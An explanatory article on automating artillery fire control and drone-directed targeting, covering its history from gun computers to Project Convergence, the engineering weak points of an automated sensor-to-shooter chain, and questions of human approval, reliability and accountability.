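# Drone-directed artillery with automated fire control and unmanned launchers

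## What artillery automation covers

Drone-directed artillery uses unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones) to find targets and watch where shells land. Over roughly seventy years, armies have automated more of the work between sighting a target and firing at it, starting with the calculations, then the passing of messages, and later the aiming of the barrel. Some armies are now testing guns and rocket launchers with no crew aboard. People tend to call all of this "autonomous artillery", which obscures the most important distinction, whether a person or a program chose the target.

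### One fire mission by hand

Artillery crews mostly shoot at targets they cannot see, because a hill or many kilometres of ground lie in between. They aim using coordinates that someone else supplies. Soldiers call this *indirect fire*. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a teaching text for new officers, compares the forward observer to the eyes, the fire-direction centre to the brain and the guns to the muscle.

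Suppose an observer on a ridge sees three trucks unloading ammunition beside a barn. The observer works out where the barn is and radios a call for fire. The fire-direction post then has two separate jobs. The first is to decide whether the target is worth the shells, which guns should take it, and whether friendly troops or civilians are close by. A commander makes this decision or sets rules under which the staff may make it. The second job is to calculate the settings for each gun from the barn's position. The crews apply the settings, load and fire. The observer watches the shells land, radios a correction if they miss, and reports the result. This whole sequence is called a *fire mission*.

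Nobody at the guns or the fire-direction post has seen the trucks. If the observer has mistaken a farmer's trucks for military ones, the others can catch the error only by asking questions or by knowing something the observer does not.

Armies station these people in different places. Grau and Bartles explained in *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age* (2018) that Russian battery commanders work away from their guns. They stay beside the infantry or tank commander they support, or go forward and call for fire themselves, while a senior officer at the battery calculates the firing data.

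Most of the automation in this field exists to shorten the *sensor-to-shooter time*, the interval between detecting a target and firing at it. *Field Artillery Effectiveness*, a chapter of a US Army gunnery manual, requires the team to keep reducing the time a mission takes. Speed matters because targets drive away and the guns are themselves targets. *Counter-battery fire* is fire at enemy artillery that has been located, often by a radar that tracks shells in flight and calculates where they were fired from. Russia's Zoopark-1 radar can reportedly locate sixty batteries in a minute, and according to Grau and Bartles, Russian planners favour short bursts of fire followed by a move.

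### Four kinds of automation

*Fire control* means the calculations and commands that turn a target's position into the aim and timing of a gun or launcher. Software that computes firing data is the oldest kind of automation covered here, and it replaces people who used printed tables and plotting instruments. Britain's Field Artillery Computer Equipment (FACE), which batteries first received in 1969, calculated the aim by successive correction. According to *British Artillery Fire Control*, a detailed online history, the computer started from a rough aim, simulated the shell's flight, compared the simulated impact with the target's location and adjusted the aim for the miss. This took about a third of the real shell's flight time. An operator typed in the target's location, and the program did not assess whether the target should be shelled.

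A gun that aims itself uses those figures to move its own barrel. The American Paladin, a tracked howitzer, has sensors that determine its position and the direction it points, and motors that aim it, according to the U.S. Army's *Digital Fire Control* (2014). Britain's AS90 howitzer also has automated aiming. The smaller British light gun received electronic sights in 2002 but no powered drives, so its crew still had to move the barrel by hand. Automatic loaders, which handle the ammunition, are separate mechanisms, and a gun can have either automated aiming or an automatic loader without the other.

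The term *unmanned fire platform* covers any gun, mortar or rocket launcher that drives, aims or fires with no crew aboard, whether a soldier steers it by radio or software follows a route. A soldier elsewhere may still choose every target, so an unmanned platform is not necessarily autonomous.

Target-selection software searches images, radar tracks or other data for objects worth attacking. Some of it is limited to *target nomination*, which means proposing targets that a person can accept or reject. Other software sends its choice to the gun as an order. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats these two forms separately and argues that a criticism of one kind of military software often doesn't apply to another. For nomination software, the common concern is *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. That concern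 doesn't apply when the order goes straight to the gun, where the larger problem is that no person checks the output at all.

A system can have the first three kinds of automation while a person chooses every target, and the British army came close to this in the 1990s. Its Battlefield Artillery Target Engagement System (BATES) entered service in 1992 and linked observers, command posts and guns through encrypted data messages. When an observer with "authorised" status pressed "send", software selected suitable batteries, created the fire orders, computed the data for each gun and displayed it to the crew. The basic requirement was that eight guns should have their data within 30 seconds on 95 per cent of occasions. The self-laying AS90 gun dates from the same period. If such a gun were mounted on a self-driving chassis, the only step left to automate would be the choice of target, which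 the observer made.

In a manual mission, people at the fire-direction post consider the observer's request before they act on it. According to *British Artillery Fire Control*, BATES could handle an authorised observer's call at that stage by software alone. This left fewer people in a position to object, even though nobody had automated target selection.

An American test in April 2019 was similar. Air Force staff selected a target and started a call for fire, then software translated their message into the Army's format and delivered it to an artillery headquarters in Kentucky. Soldiers and airmen had previously watched chat windows and retyped what they read; the software automated that work but not the targeting. Lewellen, Patrick and Jennings (2019) reported in *From Sensor to Shooter, Faster* that the transfer took only minutes.

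### Who approves the shot

Systems differ in what has to happen between choosing a target and firing. There are three possibilities.

Under *human-approved fire*, a person must accept each target before the weapon fires. BATES fits this description because no gun received orders until an observer had asked for fire on a particular place.

Under *human-supervised fire*, the system fires by itself unless a person stops it. Close-in defence guns on warships can work roughly this way against incoming missiles. There is no well-documented case of in-service artillery doing so against ground targets. In a hypothetical example, a counter-battery radar sends an enemy mortar's position to a rocket launcher, a countdown starts on a screen, and the launcher fires unless the duty officer cancels. The difference from human-approved fire can seem small until the radio link drops or the officer is busy,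 when the launcher will fire instead of waiting for approval.

*Fire without human approval* means that, once activated, the system selects and engages targets without a person reviewing each one. Participants in UN talks describe lethal autonomous weapon systems in much the same way. The nearest artillery example is a shell that releases submunitions, small warheads that search for, identify and attack targets on their own. The US military in particular took an interest in these shells from the 1980s, according to *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023). That paper is about protecting medics and the wounded and covers the munitions only briefly, so it is weak evidence of how well they work.

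Whether such shells count depends on what one takes the target to be. Someone decided to attack a particular area, and the submunition selected the vehicle within it. Hinck and colleagues emphasize the decision to attack and regard these weapons as still under human control. That seems reasonable for a warhead that searches a small patch of ground for a short time. It would be hard to justify for a drone and a gun that searched a whole district for a week after one activation, though the formal description of the two cases would be almost identical.

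American policy also classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. The commentary also criticizes the popular phrase "human in the loop" for suggesting continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. The criticism is fair, since nobody can call back an ordinary shell. The official wording, which the Department of Defense repeated in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is compatible with approving a mission rather than each target within it. The categories may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the policy directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

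### From gun computers to drone observers

The US Army began to mechanise the arithmetic in the 1950s with the electromechanical M15 Gun Data Computer, followed in the 1960s by a digital computer, the M18 or FADAC (Field Artillery Digital Automatic Computer). *British Artillery Fire Control* gives 1969 as the year FADAC entered service, but that looks wrong because the U.S. Army's *Gun Direction Computer M18*, a manual for training soldiers on it, dates from 1963. By 1970, according to the U.S. Army's *Operation of M18 Cannon Gunnery*, FADAC was officially the primary means of solving the gunnery problem in a battery's fire-direction centre.

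A draftee who repaired FADAC computers in Vietnam recalled in HistoryNet that the machine weighed over 200 pounds and that dirt and sand clogged its filters. Most of the artillerymen he talked to over the years called it useless because they could work out the settings faster by hand. Some users admitted using it as a coffee table. This is one man's memory, and he also saw signs that poor training contributed to the problem. Still, his account differs from the manual's even though both describe the same computer in the same year, and official accounts of newer systems may also differ from users' experience.

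Faster calculation helps little if the request for it travels slowly. The Field Artilleryman's *TACFIRE* (1971) judged that fire planning and fire direction had not kept pace with improvements in guns and ammunition. TACFIRE, the tactical fire direction system, placed computer centres at battalion and division level to handle requests, plans and intelligence as data. About half of the original message types in BATES followed a NATO standard derived from TACFIRE's.

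Soviet officers used to reconnoitre a target twice, once before planning a strike and again just before delivering it, and an armoured unit could leave in between. Their solution to this delay was to join sensors, command posts and weapons in a single automated system. European Security & Defence's *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024) traces the idea partly to Nikolai Ogarkov, a Chief of the General Staff who had concluded that limited nuclear war was unworkable and that conventional weapons would have to do more.

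*Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice* (Vego, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of Soviet complex. The reconnaissance-strike complex used aircraft and missiles, and the reconnaissance-fire complex used guns and rocket artillery. A commander assembled either one for a particular task from whatever sensors and weapons were available. The intended time from identifying a target to destroying it was no more than 6 to 10 minutes, with shells possibly arriving within 2 minutes in favourable conditions. Vego relied on open literature, in which Soviet writers discussed American systems and never referred directly to their own.

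The Soviet collapse interrupted the work, and Russia later resumed it. Grau and Bartles quote a Russian general who claimed that the cycle now "takes literally 10 seconds". Their paper also gives a time of three to four minutes, reported from exercises. In the videos and articles they examined, the drones had no direct link to the battery's fire control. Drone operators worked out the coordinates and gave them to observers in a reconnaissance vehicle, who passed them on. That relay would be hard to complete in ten seconds, so the general's figure may cover only the last part of the cycle.

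Drone observers are nearly as old as gun computers. A 1956 Signal Corps publication, quoted in Thompson's *Signal Corps radio-controlled drones* (2025), said a radio-controlled target plane with cameras would give commanders aerial photographs of the front in less than an hour. An hour-old photograph is a poor guide to the position of moving vehicles. The US Army bought its first such drone, the SD-1, in 1959 and expected it to spot targets for artillery. The proposed unit would have had more than 40 soldiers, twelve drones, film cameras, and a darkroom on the back of a truck, according to The Week's *The U.S. Army got its first drones 55 years ago*. The Army bought 1,485 of the aircraft, according to Army Aviation, and none saw combat. In 1965 the Chief of Staff barred spending on a complete drone system until the Army had set formal requirements.

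Live television allowed a drone to serve as an artillery observer, seeing where a shell lands so that the next one can be corrected. Signal Corps engineers had flown a television drone as early as 1956. The Aquila programme, which Gossett described in *US Army remotely piloted vehicle supporting technology program*, aimed to build a small reusable drone that would find and designate targets for artillery. But it was the Navy that used a working system in war. The Pioneer drone went to sea on the battleship Iowa in December 1986, and in the Gulf War of 1991 the Missouri used one to direct its 16-inch guns against Iraqi positions on Faylaka Island.

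Shortly afterwards the Wisconsin sent its own Pioneer low over the island. The defenders heard the engine, guessed what would follow, and waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets at the aircraft. According to the U.S. Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)* page, the drone's crew called the ship's commanding officer to ask what to do. The Navy tells this as an anecdote and has surely polished it. Even so, people whose job was to spot for the guns recognised a surrender on their screen and referred it to a superior. An automated system with nobody watching the video would need another way to do both.

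### What outsiders can verify

Apart from target-seeking submunitions, the open record neither confirms nor rules out that any army has fielded artillery that fires without human approval. A News, a Turkish news channel, noted in its report on the 2026 UN weapons conference in Geneva that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack. Wood and colleagues had the same problem in their survey of military software, and where secrecy was heavy they had to extrapolate from what armies were likely to want.

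Better photographs would do little to show whether a launcher fires with human approval, under supervision or without either, because the same launcher could operate in any of these ways and leave the same crater. The difference lies in a software setting and in logs that an army has little reason to publish. In BATES, an observer's "authorised" status determined whether a call for fire went through automatically, and nobody watching the guns could have known which observers had it. Public claims are weak evidence because a manufacturer or a general may overstate what a system does alone, while a government that expects legal trouble may understate it. Firing logs or testimony from the people who ran the system would be much better evidence.

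Because there is so little direct evidence about removing the person who approves fire, the consequences have to be inferred from similar cases. They concern reliability, escalation and accountability. Reliability here means that the system hits what its operators meant it to hit. The 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. It used the term "unintended engagement" for force that strikes people or objects the operators did not mean to attack.

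Escalation would be a danger even if every component worked as designed. If two armies on a tense border each had a radar that locates guns and a launcher that immediately fires back, one stray shell could start an exchange that lasts several rounds before any officer on either side learns of it.

The UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability before the Geneva conference. If the observer misjudges the trucks beside the barn, an investigator knows whom to question. But if a program misjudges them, the investigator has to choose among the officer who switched it on, the commander who set its search area and the company that built it, and each can plausibly blame one of the others.

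## Engineering analysis of the chain from drone to gun

Suppose a drone, instead of a human observer, finds the three trucks beside the barn, and software does all the work between the video and the shell. That work has eight stages: detecting an object, identifying it, locating it, checking for friendly troops and protected sites, assigning a weapon, computing the aim, firing, and assessing the result. Each stage relies on the previous stage's output and usually has no way to test it. For example, if the aiming program receives the location of the wrong barn, it will compute the aim just as exactly as it would for the right one.

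Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer writing in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), observes that every handoff in the chain adds delay and another chance of error. Automating a handoff removes most of the delay, but its effect on error depends on what the person there was doing. A soldier who retyped coordinates sometimes got a digit wrong, but might also have questioned a report of ammunition stored next to an occupied farmhouse.

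### From video to coordinates

Detection software searches the drone's video for objects of interest and passes on only the part of the picture where it finds one, whereas a human observer also sees the rest of the scene. A false alarm wastes time because somebody has to rule it out later. A missed object is harder to notice because the software passes nothing on, so people later in the chain don't know there was anything to find. Missing a family walking towards the target is worse than missing a tank.

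Identification attaches a label such as "military truck", often with a confidence score. A later section covers how often recognition software gets the label wrong, but even a correct label can lead to the wrong target, for example if a farmer has bought an old army truck. Software that classifies a single frame of video works only from the vehicle's shape, so it lacks what an observer might have learned by watching the farm all morning.

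An enemy can also use decoys to exploit a chain that attacks a target as soon as it is labelled. *Unmanned Aerial Systems as a Catalyst for Artillery Kill Chain Compression* (Havlík, Mušinka and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the Nagorno-Karabakh war between Azerbaijan and Armenia. On 30 September 2020, near Papravend, an Azerbaijani sensor picked up what looked like an air-defence system, a high-priority target. The Azerbaijanis attacked immediately, without a closer look, and used precision munitions on decoys.

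The software next converts a point in the image into a position on the map, using the drone's own position, the camera's direction and the distance to the ground in view. At a range of three kilometres, an error of one degree in the camera's direction shifts the result by about 50 metres, which could move the aim from a group of trucks to a nearby farmhouse. A person plotting the position by hand had a chance to notice an implausible result, such as trucks in the middle of a pond.

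The US Army's main counter-battery radar, the Q-53, locates a firing weapon almost instantly, but it shows only where the weapon was when it fired. According to the Lieber Institute article, the radar fix doesn't show what surrounds the firing point or whether the weapon is still there, so an attack based on an unchecked fix may land inside a restricted area or on an empty field.

### Checking for friendly troops and protected sites

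The next stage is *clearance of fires*. Alexei Hoffman, a former US Army forward observer, described the traditional version in an essay for the Modern War Institute. A fire support officer checks the request against the plan and the positions of friendly troops, airspace staff make sure that no aircraft is in the shell's path, and a commander or a delegate approves the mission. Armies divided these checks among several people because no single person had all the information.

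In the summer of 2023, Hoffman saw two soldiers behind a school in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, complete a much shorter version of the sequence in ninety seconds. One flew the drone while the other watched its video on one screen and friendly positions on another, and did every check himself. An American system called Project Shrike automates more of the work. Its software drafts the call for fire from the drone's video, and a soldier at a screen approves or refuses it. The 101st Airborne Division has tested it at a training centre. Hoffman objects that no US Army publication sets out what that soldier must know.

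His objection is strong. An "accept" button keeps the approval step, but the person pressing it may have far less information than the staff who used to share the work. The drone's camera doesn't show a neighbouring battalion's plan, a helicopter that took off twenty minutes ago, or a patrol that moved without reporting its new position. American joint doctrine, as Hoffman summarises it, warns against relying on any single safeguard to clear fires, including the digital trackers that display friendly troops.

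Software can compare the target's coordinates with a list of protected sites, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship, and it will do this faster and more consistently than a tired officer. The comparison will miss a clinic that doctors set up in a barn last week if nobody has added it to the list.

Many soldiers nevertheless consider the old procedure too slow. A US Army article on DVIDS, the American military's media service, argues that waiting for higher headquarters to clear the airspace won't work against an equally capable enemy. Modern War Institute's *The Modern King of Battle* gives the example of hypersonic missiles, which leave no time to notify other units by hand. It proposes that the system that detects the threat also cue the counterstrike.

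They are right about the delay. Ezekannagha identifies validation and deconfliction (keeping fires and aircraft out of each other's way) as the main limits on the speed of counter-battery fire. A Pentagon research programme called ASTARTE tries to shorten the airspace check by assembling a live picture of who is flying where. A computer seems well suited to this check because it mostly involves comparing known positions and times. The unreported patrol is a harder case because it is missing from both the staff's map and the program's. A staff officer, however, might remember that the patrol had been out of contact for an hour and decide to wait.

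### Choosing which target to attack

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Fires in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* describes targeting as a cycle of prioritising, locating and engaging targets in order of their value to tactical objectives. To automate this cycle, someone has to express each target's value as a number. Weapon assignment then becomes an optimisation problem, in which a program scores every pairing of weapon and target and looks for the combination with the best total.

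Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, set out a typical formula for simulated missile interceptors. Artillery would need different terms, but the general idea carries over. Each pairing gets a cost:

cost = *a* × distance + *b* × relative speed + *c* × target priority + *d* × relevance to the mission

The letters are weights that someone chooses beforehand, and the program selects the assignment with the lowest total cost, so urgent targets need small priority numbers. If a programmer reversed the scale, the software would run without errors but favour the least important targets.

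The choice of target depends heavily on the values assigned. In a toy example, one gun is free and can attack either an enemy mortar or the trucks beside the barn. Each target's score is its value multiplied by the chance of a successful attack, and this time a higher score is better. The mortar is worth 10 points and the chance of success is 50 per cent. For the trucks, the chance is 80 per cent.

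| Values set in advance | Score for the mortar | Score for the trucks | Target attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks worth 6 | 5.0 | 4.8 | Mortar |
| Trucks worth 7 | 5.0 | 5.6 | Trucks |
| Trucks worth 7, with a 10% chance that they are a farmer's and worth nothing | 5.0 | 5.04 | Trucks |
| The same, with a 50-point penalty for hitting a farmer's trucks | 5.0 | 1.04 | Mortar |

The situation on the ground is the same in the first two rows, but in the second the gun fires at the barn because somebody, perhaps weeks earlier, typed a 7 instead of a 6. The penalty in the last row matters even more, because without it the program scores a farmer's death the same as a wasted shell.

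Choosing these numbers is a command decision, even if a technician enters them. Under the older procedure, a commander could weigh each request as it arrived and account for unforeseen circumstances. With fixed values, the commander decides once for a whole class of targets, before seeing any of them.

A penalty also does not prohibit an attack. If the commander raises the value of the trucks to 13, the program attacks them despite the 50-point penalty. Autenrieb and Ostermann note that some optimisation methods can enforce hard constraints, which no score can outweigh. Such a constraint would protect a hospital better, but the program would still need the hospital's location.

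Autenrieb and Ostermann consider fixed weights brittle because they suit one scenario and fail in another. They propose having a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, judge the whole situation without predefined weights. They report more consistent assignments in simulation, but this is weak evidence of how the method would perform with artillery firing near civilians. Removing the weights also reduces accountability, because a commander can sign off on a fixed weight, even a badly chosen one, and an investigator can read it afterwards.

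### Computing, firing and assessing

Computing the aim is the oldest automated stage and probably the most dependable. A computer calculates the gun's settings from the target's location, the gun's location, the weather and the ammunition. Staff who did this by hand could question an odd result, such as a gun pointing towards their own infantry, but a computer can check for one only if somebody anticipated the problem. Without such a check, a wrong gun position or an old weather report produces settings that look as precise as correct ones.

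Once a shell is launched at the firing stage, it can no longer be stopped. Gun crews can't see the target, but they can see a friendly helicopter overhead or hear someone shouting to stop. An unmanned launcher has nobody beside it, so it needs sensors to detect local hazards and a link to receive stop orders.

Assessment should establish what the shell hit and whether to fire again. According to the Lieber Institute article, armies often delay or skip this step. The Australian Army Research Centre article suggests that machine learning could summarise damage over wide areas, and that other programs could record which weapons worked best and use the results to guide later attacks. This would be useful, but it would also let one error affect many missions. If the software counted a burning decoy as a destroyed missile launcher, it would remove an intact launcher from the target list and record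 a success for the weapon. If it mistook smoke for a surviving target, it might order a second attack while people were helping those wounded in the first.

### Why faster is not more accurate

A truck moving at 10 metres a second covers 12 kilometres in twenty minutes, so a position that old is useless for targeting it. Shortening the chain from drone to gun to one minute helps considerably, but the truck may still be 600 metres from where the drone saw it.

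Software cannot shorten the time a projectile spends in flight. Ezekannagha gives the example of a rocket launcher firing at a target 50 kilometres away. The rocket takes about a minute to arrive, and validation, deconfliction, approval and transmission take another one to two minutes at best. Even if software cut the time for those steps to zero, a truck that kept driving would travel 600 metres while the rocket was in the air. Hitting it would require predicting its route, using a weapon that can steer towards it, or waiting for it to stop.

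Faster fire does not correct a wrong identification. If the trucks belong to a farmer, a shell that arrives after thirty seconds may be more likely to kill civilians than one that arrives after ten minutes, because ten minutes of watching might have shown children climbing out of a cab.

Havlík and colleagues used video of five engagements in Nagorno-Karabakh to estimate how fast such chains run in war. They estimated 15 to 25 seconds from detection to identification, another 20 to 35 seconds to a decision, and another 30 to 50 seconds to the strike, with a typical total of one to two minutes. These figures are rough because they rest partly on the researchers' own judgement and because several of the attacks used missiles or exploding drones instead of guns. The selection rules also required video of a destroyed target, which excludes failed attacks. One of the five engagements is the attack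 on the decoys near Papravend, where the chain was fast but hit the wrong target.

Weather causes some of the delay. In October and November 2025, around Pokrovsk and nearby towns in eastern Ukraine, low cloud and fog prevented drone operators from identifying targets they had already detected. Havlík and colleagues report that the operators called off missions, which lengthened the chain from seconds to tens of minutes or hours. A program under pressure to meet a time limit would need a rule for this situation, and the rule would have to allow holding fire when identification is uncertain.

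Old information can also make it unclear what a person approved. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of armed drones against a particular formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. American policy allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a specific group of targets that an operator has selected, but it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. A faster chain would make such cases rarer but wouldn't settle what the operator had approved when they did occur.

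### How small errors add up

If five stages each work 98 per cent of the time and fail independently, the chance that all five work is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. Roughly one mission in ten therefore fails at some stage, even though each stage performs very well when tested alone. With eight such stages, the chance that all of them work falls to about 85 per cent.

This calculation does not account for the consequences of each failure. A lost message usually means that nobody fires, which leaves troops without support but does not harm civilians. A wrong identification can lead to an accurate strike on the wrong people even when every later stage works correctly. A single reliability figure for the whole chain is therefore of limited use, because two systems with the same 90 per cent success rate can pose very different dangers.

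The stages also may not fail independently. If identification, clearance and damage assessment all rely on the same blurred video, all three can go wrong together. Failures are then concentrated in fewer missions, so the overall success rate may be higher than multiplying the stages' success rates suggests, but no later stage catches these failures.

A human check can reduce the number of mistaken attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software misidentifies the target in 20 of every 1,000 missions and a reviewer catches 15 of those mistakes. Five mistaken attacks remain, compared with 20 without the reviewer. If the faster system without a reviewer also carries out three times as many missions, there are 60 mistaken attacks, even though the software is equally accurate. The reviewer's catch rate is the most important of these numbers. A reviewer who sees only the same blurred picture,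 with a label already attached, may catch very few mistakes.

### Messages, radio links and satellite navigation

The stages often run on different computers from different suppliers, and one system may not be able to read another's messages. Lewellen and colleagues, whose 2019 test passed a target from the Air Force to the Army, explain that messages don't always convert one for one. Sometimes several messages in one format go into a single message in the other, so the converter has to wait for the missing parts or fill the gaps.

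Automatic conversion eliminates typing mistakes, which can be serious, as accident investigations covered later show. But a faulty conversion rule repeats its error every time it applies, while a clerk who mistypes a coordinate spoils one mission. Conversion can also lose information. If an observer's system has a field for "suspected" and the gun's system has no equivalent, a suspected target may arrive simply as a target.

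Lewellen and colleagues concluded from the 2019 test that artillery units also needed more standard ways of passing messages to the other services, including observer mission updates. If nobody tells the observer when the shells will land beside the barn, the observer may be looking elsewhere. Updates must also reach the guns, such as "they're driving away" or "there are civilians in the yard". A slow link that carries every message is better than one that delivers the first call for fire in seconds but loses the messages that follow.

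These networks need constant upkeep. Gracey, Higgins and Limpert, writing about fire-direction centres in US Army battalions, report that many units struggle to build the digital network and database their fire-control software needs. An automated chain would depend on the same data, with fewer people to notice gaps in it.

Radio is a weak point even without enemy jamming. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer cited by Hoffman, served with a Ukrainian drone team and wrote that arranging a single drone strike could take more than thirty minutes. The team spent much of that time coordinating with other friendly teams so that their drones' control signals didn't jam each other. Faster target recognition would have done little to shorten that delay.

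Satellite navigation can fail in two ways. Jamming blocks the signal, and a well-designed system will detect the loss and fall back on other sensors or stop. Deception supplies a false signal, which can give a drone or a launcher a wrong position that looks normal. The error then passes into the target's coordinates or the gun's aim, so even correct calculations afterward will direct fire at the wrong place. Havlík and colleagues advise artillery officers not to assume that satellite navigation will be available. A person with a map is a slow backup that jamming does not affect.

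### When the link to the human fails

A designer must decide in advance what an unmanned launcher does if it loses contact with its human controller. If it holds fire, an enemy with a good jammer can stop the whole battery from firing. If it continues to choose and attack targets, it does so without human approval, and it may also lack current information about friendly troops and civilians.

Human-supervised fire is especially vulnerable to jamming because the launcher cannot distinguish a blocked cancellation from an officer's decision not to object. A supervised launcher therefore needs an extra rule that stops it when the link drops. Without that rule, an enemy can take away the supervisor's ability to cancel fire by jamming the link.

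Under the U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications was not to select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. Its replacement, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), contains a more general test. A system must complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator. With the link down, the operator can't provide input, so a system that reaches those limits must stop, but the test alone doesn't require it to stop before then.

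The case for letting a launcher continue without communications is military. War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. An enemy will certainly try to jam a launcher, and one that stops firing when jammed is of little use to the troops it was meant to protect. This is a serious argument for weapons that can finish a task alone, but a weaker one for letting them pick new tasks.

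American plans may be moving towards more autonomous systems. Targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both can be true, since the official was describing current systems and the doctrine describes future ones. The Army's guidance of 1 October 2026 calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That phrase could cover anything from a driverless launcher to one that chooses its own targets.

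One compromise is to let a disconnected launcher attack only targets that a person has already approved, and to cancel each approval after a fixed time. That time is hard to choose because it depends on the target. An hour might be reasonable for a concrete bunker, but if the target is three trucks beside a barn, five minutes is long enough for the soldiers to leave and the farmer to return.

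## Field trials of automated links and unmanned launchers

Since 2020, armies and manufacturers have tested many of these stages on firing ranges. Some trials automated the transfer of target data to a gun with an ordinary crew. Others used an uncrewed rocket launcher, with people doing the targeting. In nearly all of them, a person chose or approved the target. The exception is a Swedish flight in January 2026, in which a drone reportedly selected and attacked a vehicle, with no gun involved.

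### Twenty seconds at Yuma

Project Convergence 2020 is the trial with the fullest public record. US Army Futures Command, the headquarters that develops the Army's new weapons, held it at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in August and September 2020 to link sensors, software and weapons that separate teams had built. Satellites photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington State, according to C4ISRNET's *US Army uses satellites to affect the state of the battlefield* (2020). A program called Prometheus searched the images for threats and converted them into target data, which a satellite link carried to Arizona. There a second program, FIRESTORM, recommended a weapon, an operator approved it, and the order went to the weapon or its crew. In other runs, a Gray Eagle drone processed its own sensor data and identified a threat without sending the raw data to a command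 post.

Reporters watched the live firing on 23 September. C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army’s futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* reports that in the first engagement FIRESTORM recommended a prototype long-range howitzer, the operators agreed, and the gun fired at a target 40 kilometres away. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the exercise, told the visitors that the technology to remove the human existed but that the Army would not use it for decisions of life or death. Humans approved the fire, but the approval was quick. Operators worked from a map of friendly and enemy positions, could call up images, and needed only a few clicks to send an order.

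Army officials claimed that the system had cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, but they gave different figures elsewhere. General Mike Murray, the head of the command, gave one shortly before the demonstration (Breaking Defense, *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*) and another a year later in an article he wrote with a fellow officer (Murray and Hagner, 2021, *Project Convergence*). Lieutenant General James Richardson gave a third at a think-tank event (CSIS, *Project Convergence*).

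| Account | Clock starts | Clock stops | Usual time | Time in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET | Sensor data collected | Weapon ordered to engage | 20 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Breaking Defense | Satellite or drone detects the target | Artillery opens fire | Tens of minutes | Under 20 seconds in some runs |
| Murray and Hagner | "Sensor", not defined further | "Shooter", not defined further | 10 to 20 minutes | Under 30 seconds |
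| CSIS | Soldier sees the target | Shells land | About 14 minutes | "Seconds", after the 2021 event |

Comparing the 20 seconds with Richardson's 14 minutes would exaggerate the gain, because only the 14 minutes include the shells' flight. In the 40-kilometre shot, the flight took longer than everything from identifying the target to sending the order, so counting until impact would more than double the figure. The measured time also leaves out any wait for a satellite to come into position. According to C4ISRNET, it also depended on the quality of the network and the number of relays the data passed through. Even so, a chain that took two or three minutes with the shell's flight included would be much faster than one that took 14.

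Outside observers treated the 20-second figure with some caution. The Army had set it as a goal in advance, as Cox (2020) reported the week before in *Army's New Target Tracking System Aims to Quicken Artillery Kills*. Roque, who watched the firing for the defence publisher Janes, wrote in *Lessons learned* that the Army had "seemingly achieved" the goal, though the chain of events was hard to follow at times. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *The Army's Project Convergence* (2020) that the sequence "supposedly" took 20 seconds, and kept the word in its 2022 update. Willie Nelson, whose Army team ran the satellite part, told C4ISRNET that they had completed the chain about 350 times in six weeks, but he gave no average time or count of wrong targets.

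Two of the attacks that the reporters watched failed. In one, according to C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure*, a Gray Eagle was guiding a glide munition from a second drone when the network connection dropped, and the munition missed. In the other, a shell from the prototype howitzer landed beside its target and did not explode. Only the lost connection counts against the automated chain, since a dud shell would also have failed if someone had calculated the aim by hand.

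The network needed constant attention. Engineers rewrote code every night, and on many days crosswinds grounded the drones meant to relay signals. Coffman admitted afterwards that the network, which the Army had built for the event, would not be "sufficient to scale", according to Lacdan (2020), in *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*. Officials also called the target-recognition software brittle, even though the Army had collected more than 3.5 million images of vehicles to train it. In some engagements operators sent a drone to check what Prometheus had found, which was sensible but would have added time.

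The 2021 event was much larger, with about 7,000 people and 107 technologies. It was also better designed as an experiment. Generals from five services spent about six months agreeing on five questions for it to answer, and more than 300 analysts and data collectors gathered evidence in the desert. The public, however, mostly heard that fourteen minutes had been cut to "seconds".

In 2024 an Army adviser, Alex Miller, claimed another increase of "two orders of magnitude" in the speed at which data reached weapons crews, according to Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024). He must have meant the data transfer alone, because a hundredfold improvement on the whole 20-second chain would cut it to a fifth of a second, less time than an operator needs to press a button. Miller attributed part of the success to simpler procedures, which did not require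 artificial intelligence. Soldiers had stopped over-classifying information, so they could send it to allies and other services without routing it through a person, and a shared task board had replaced PowerPoint slides.

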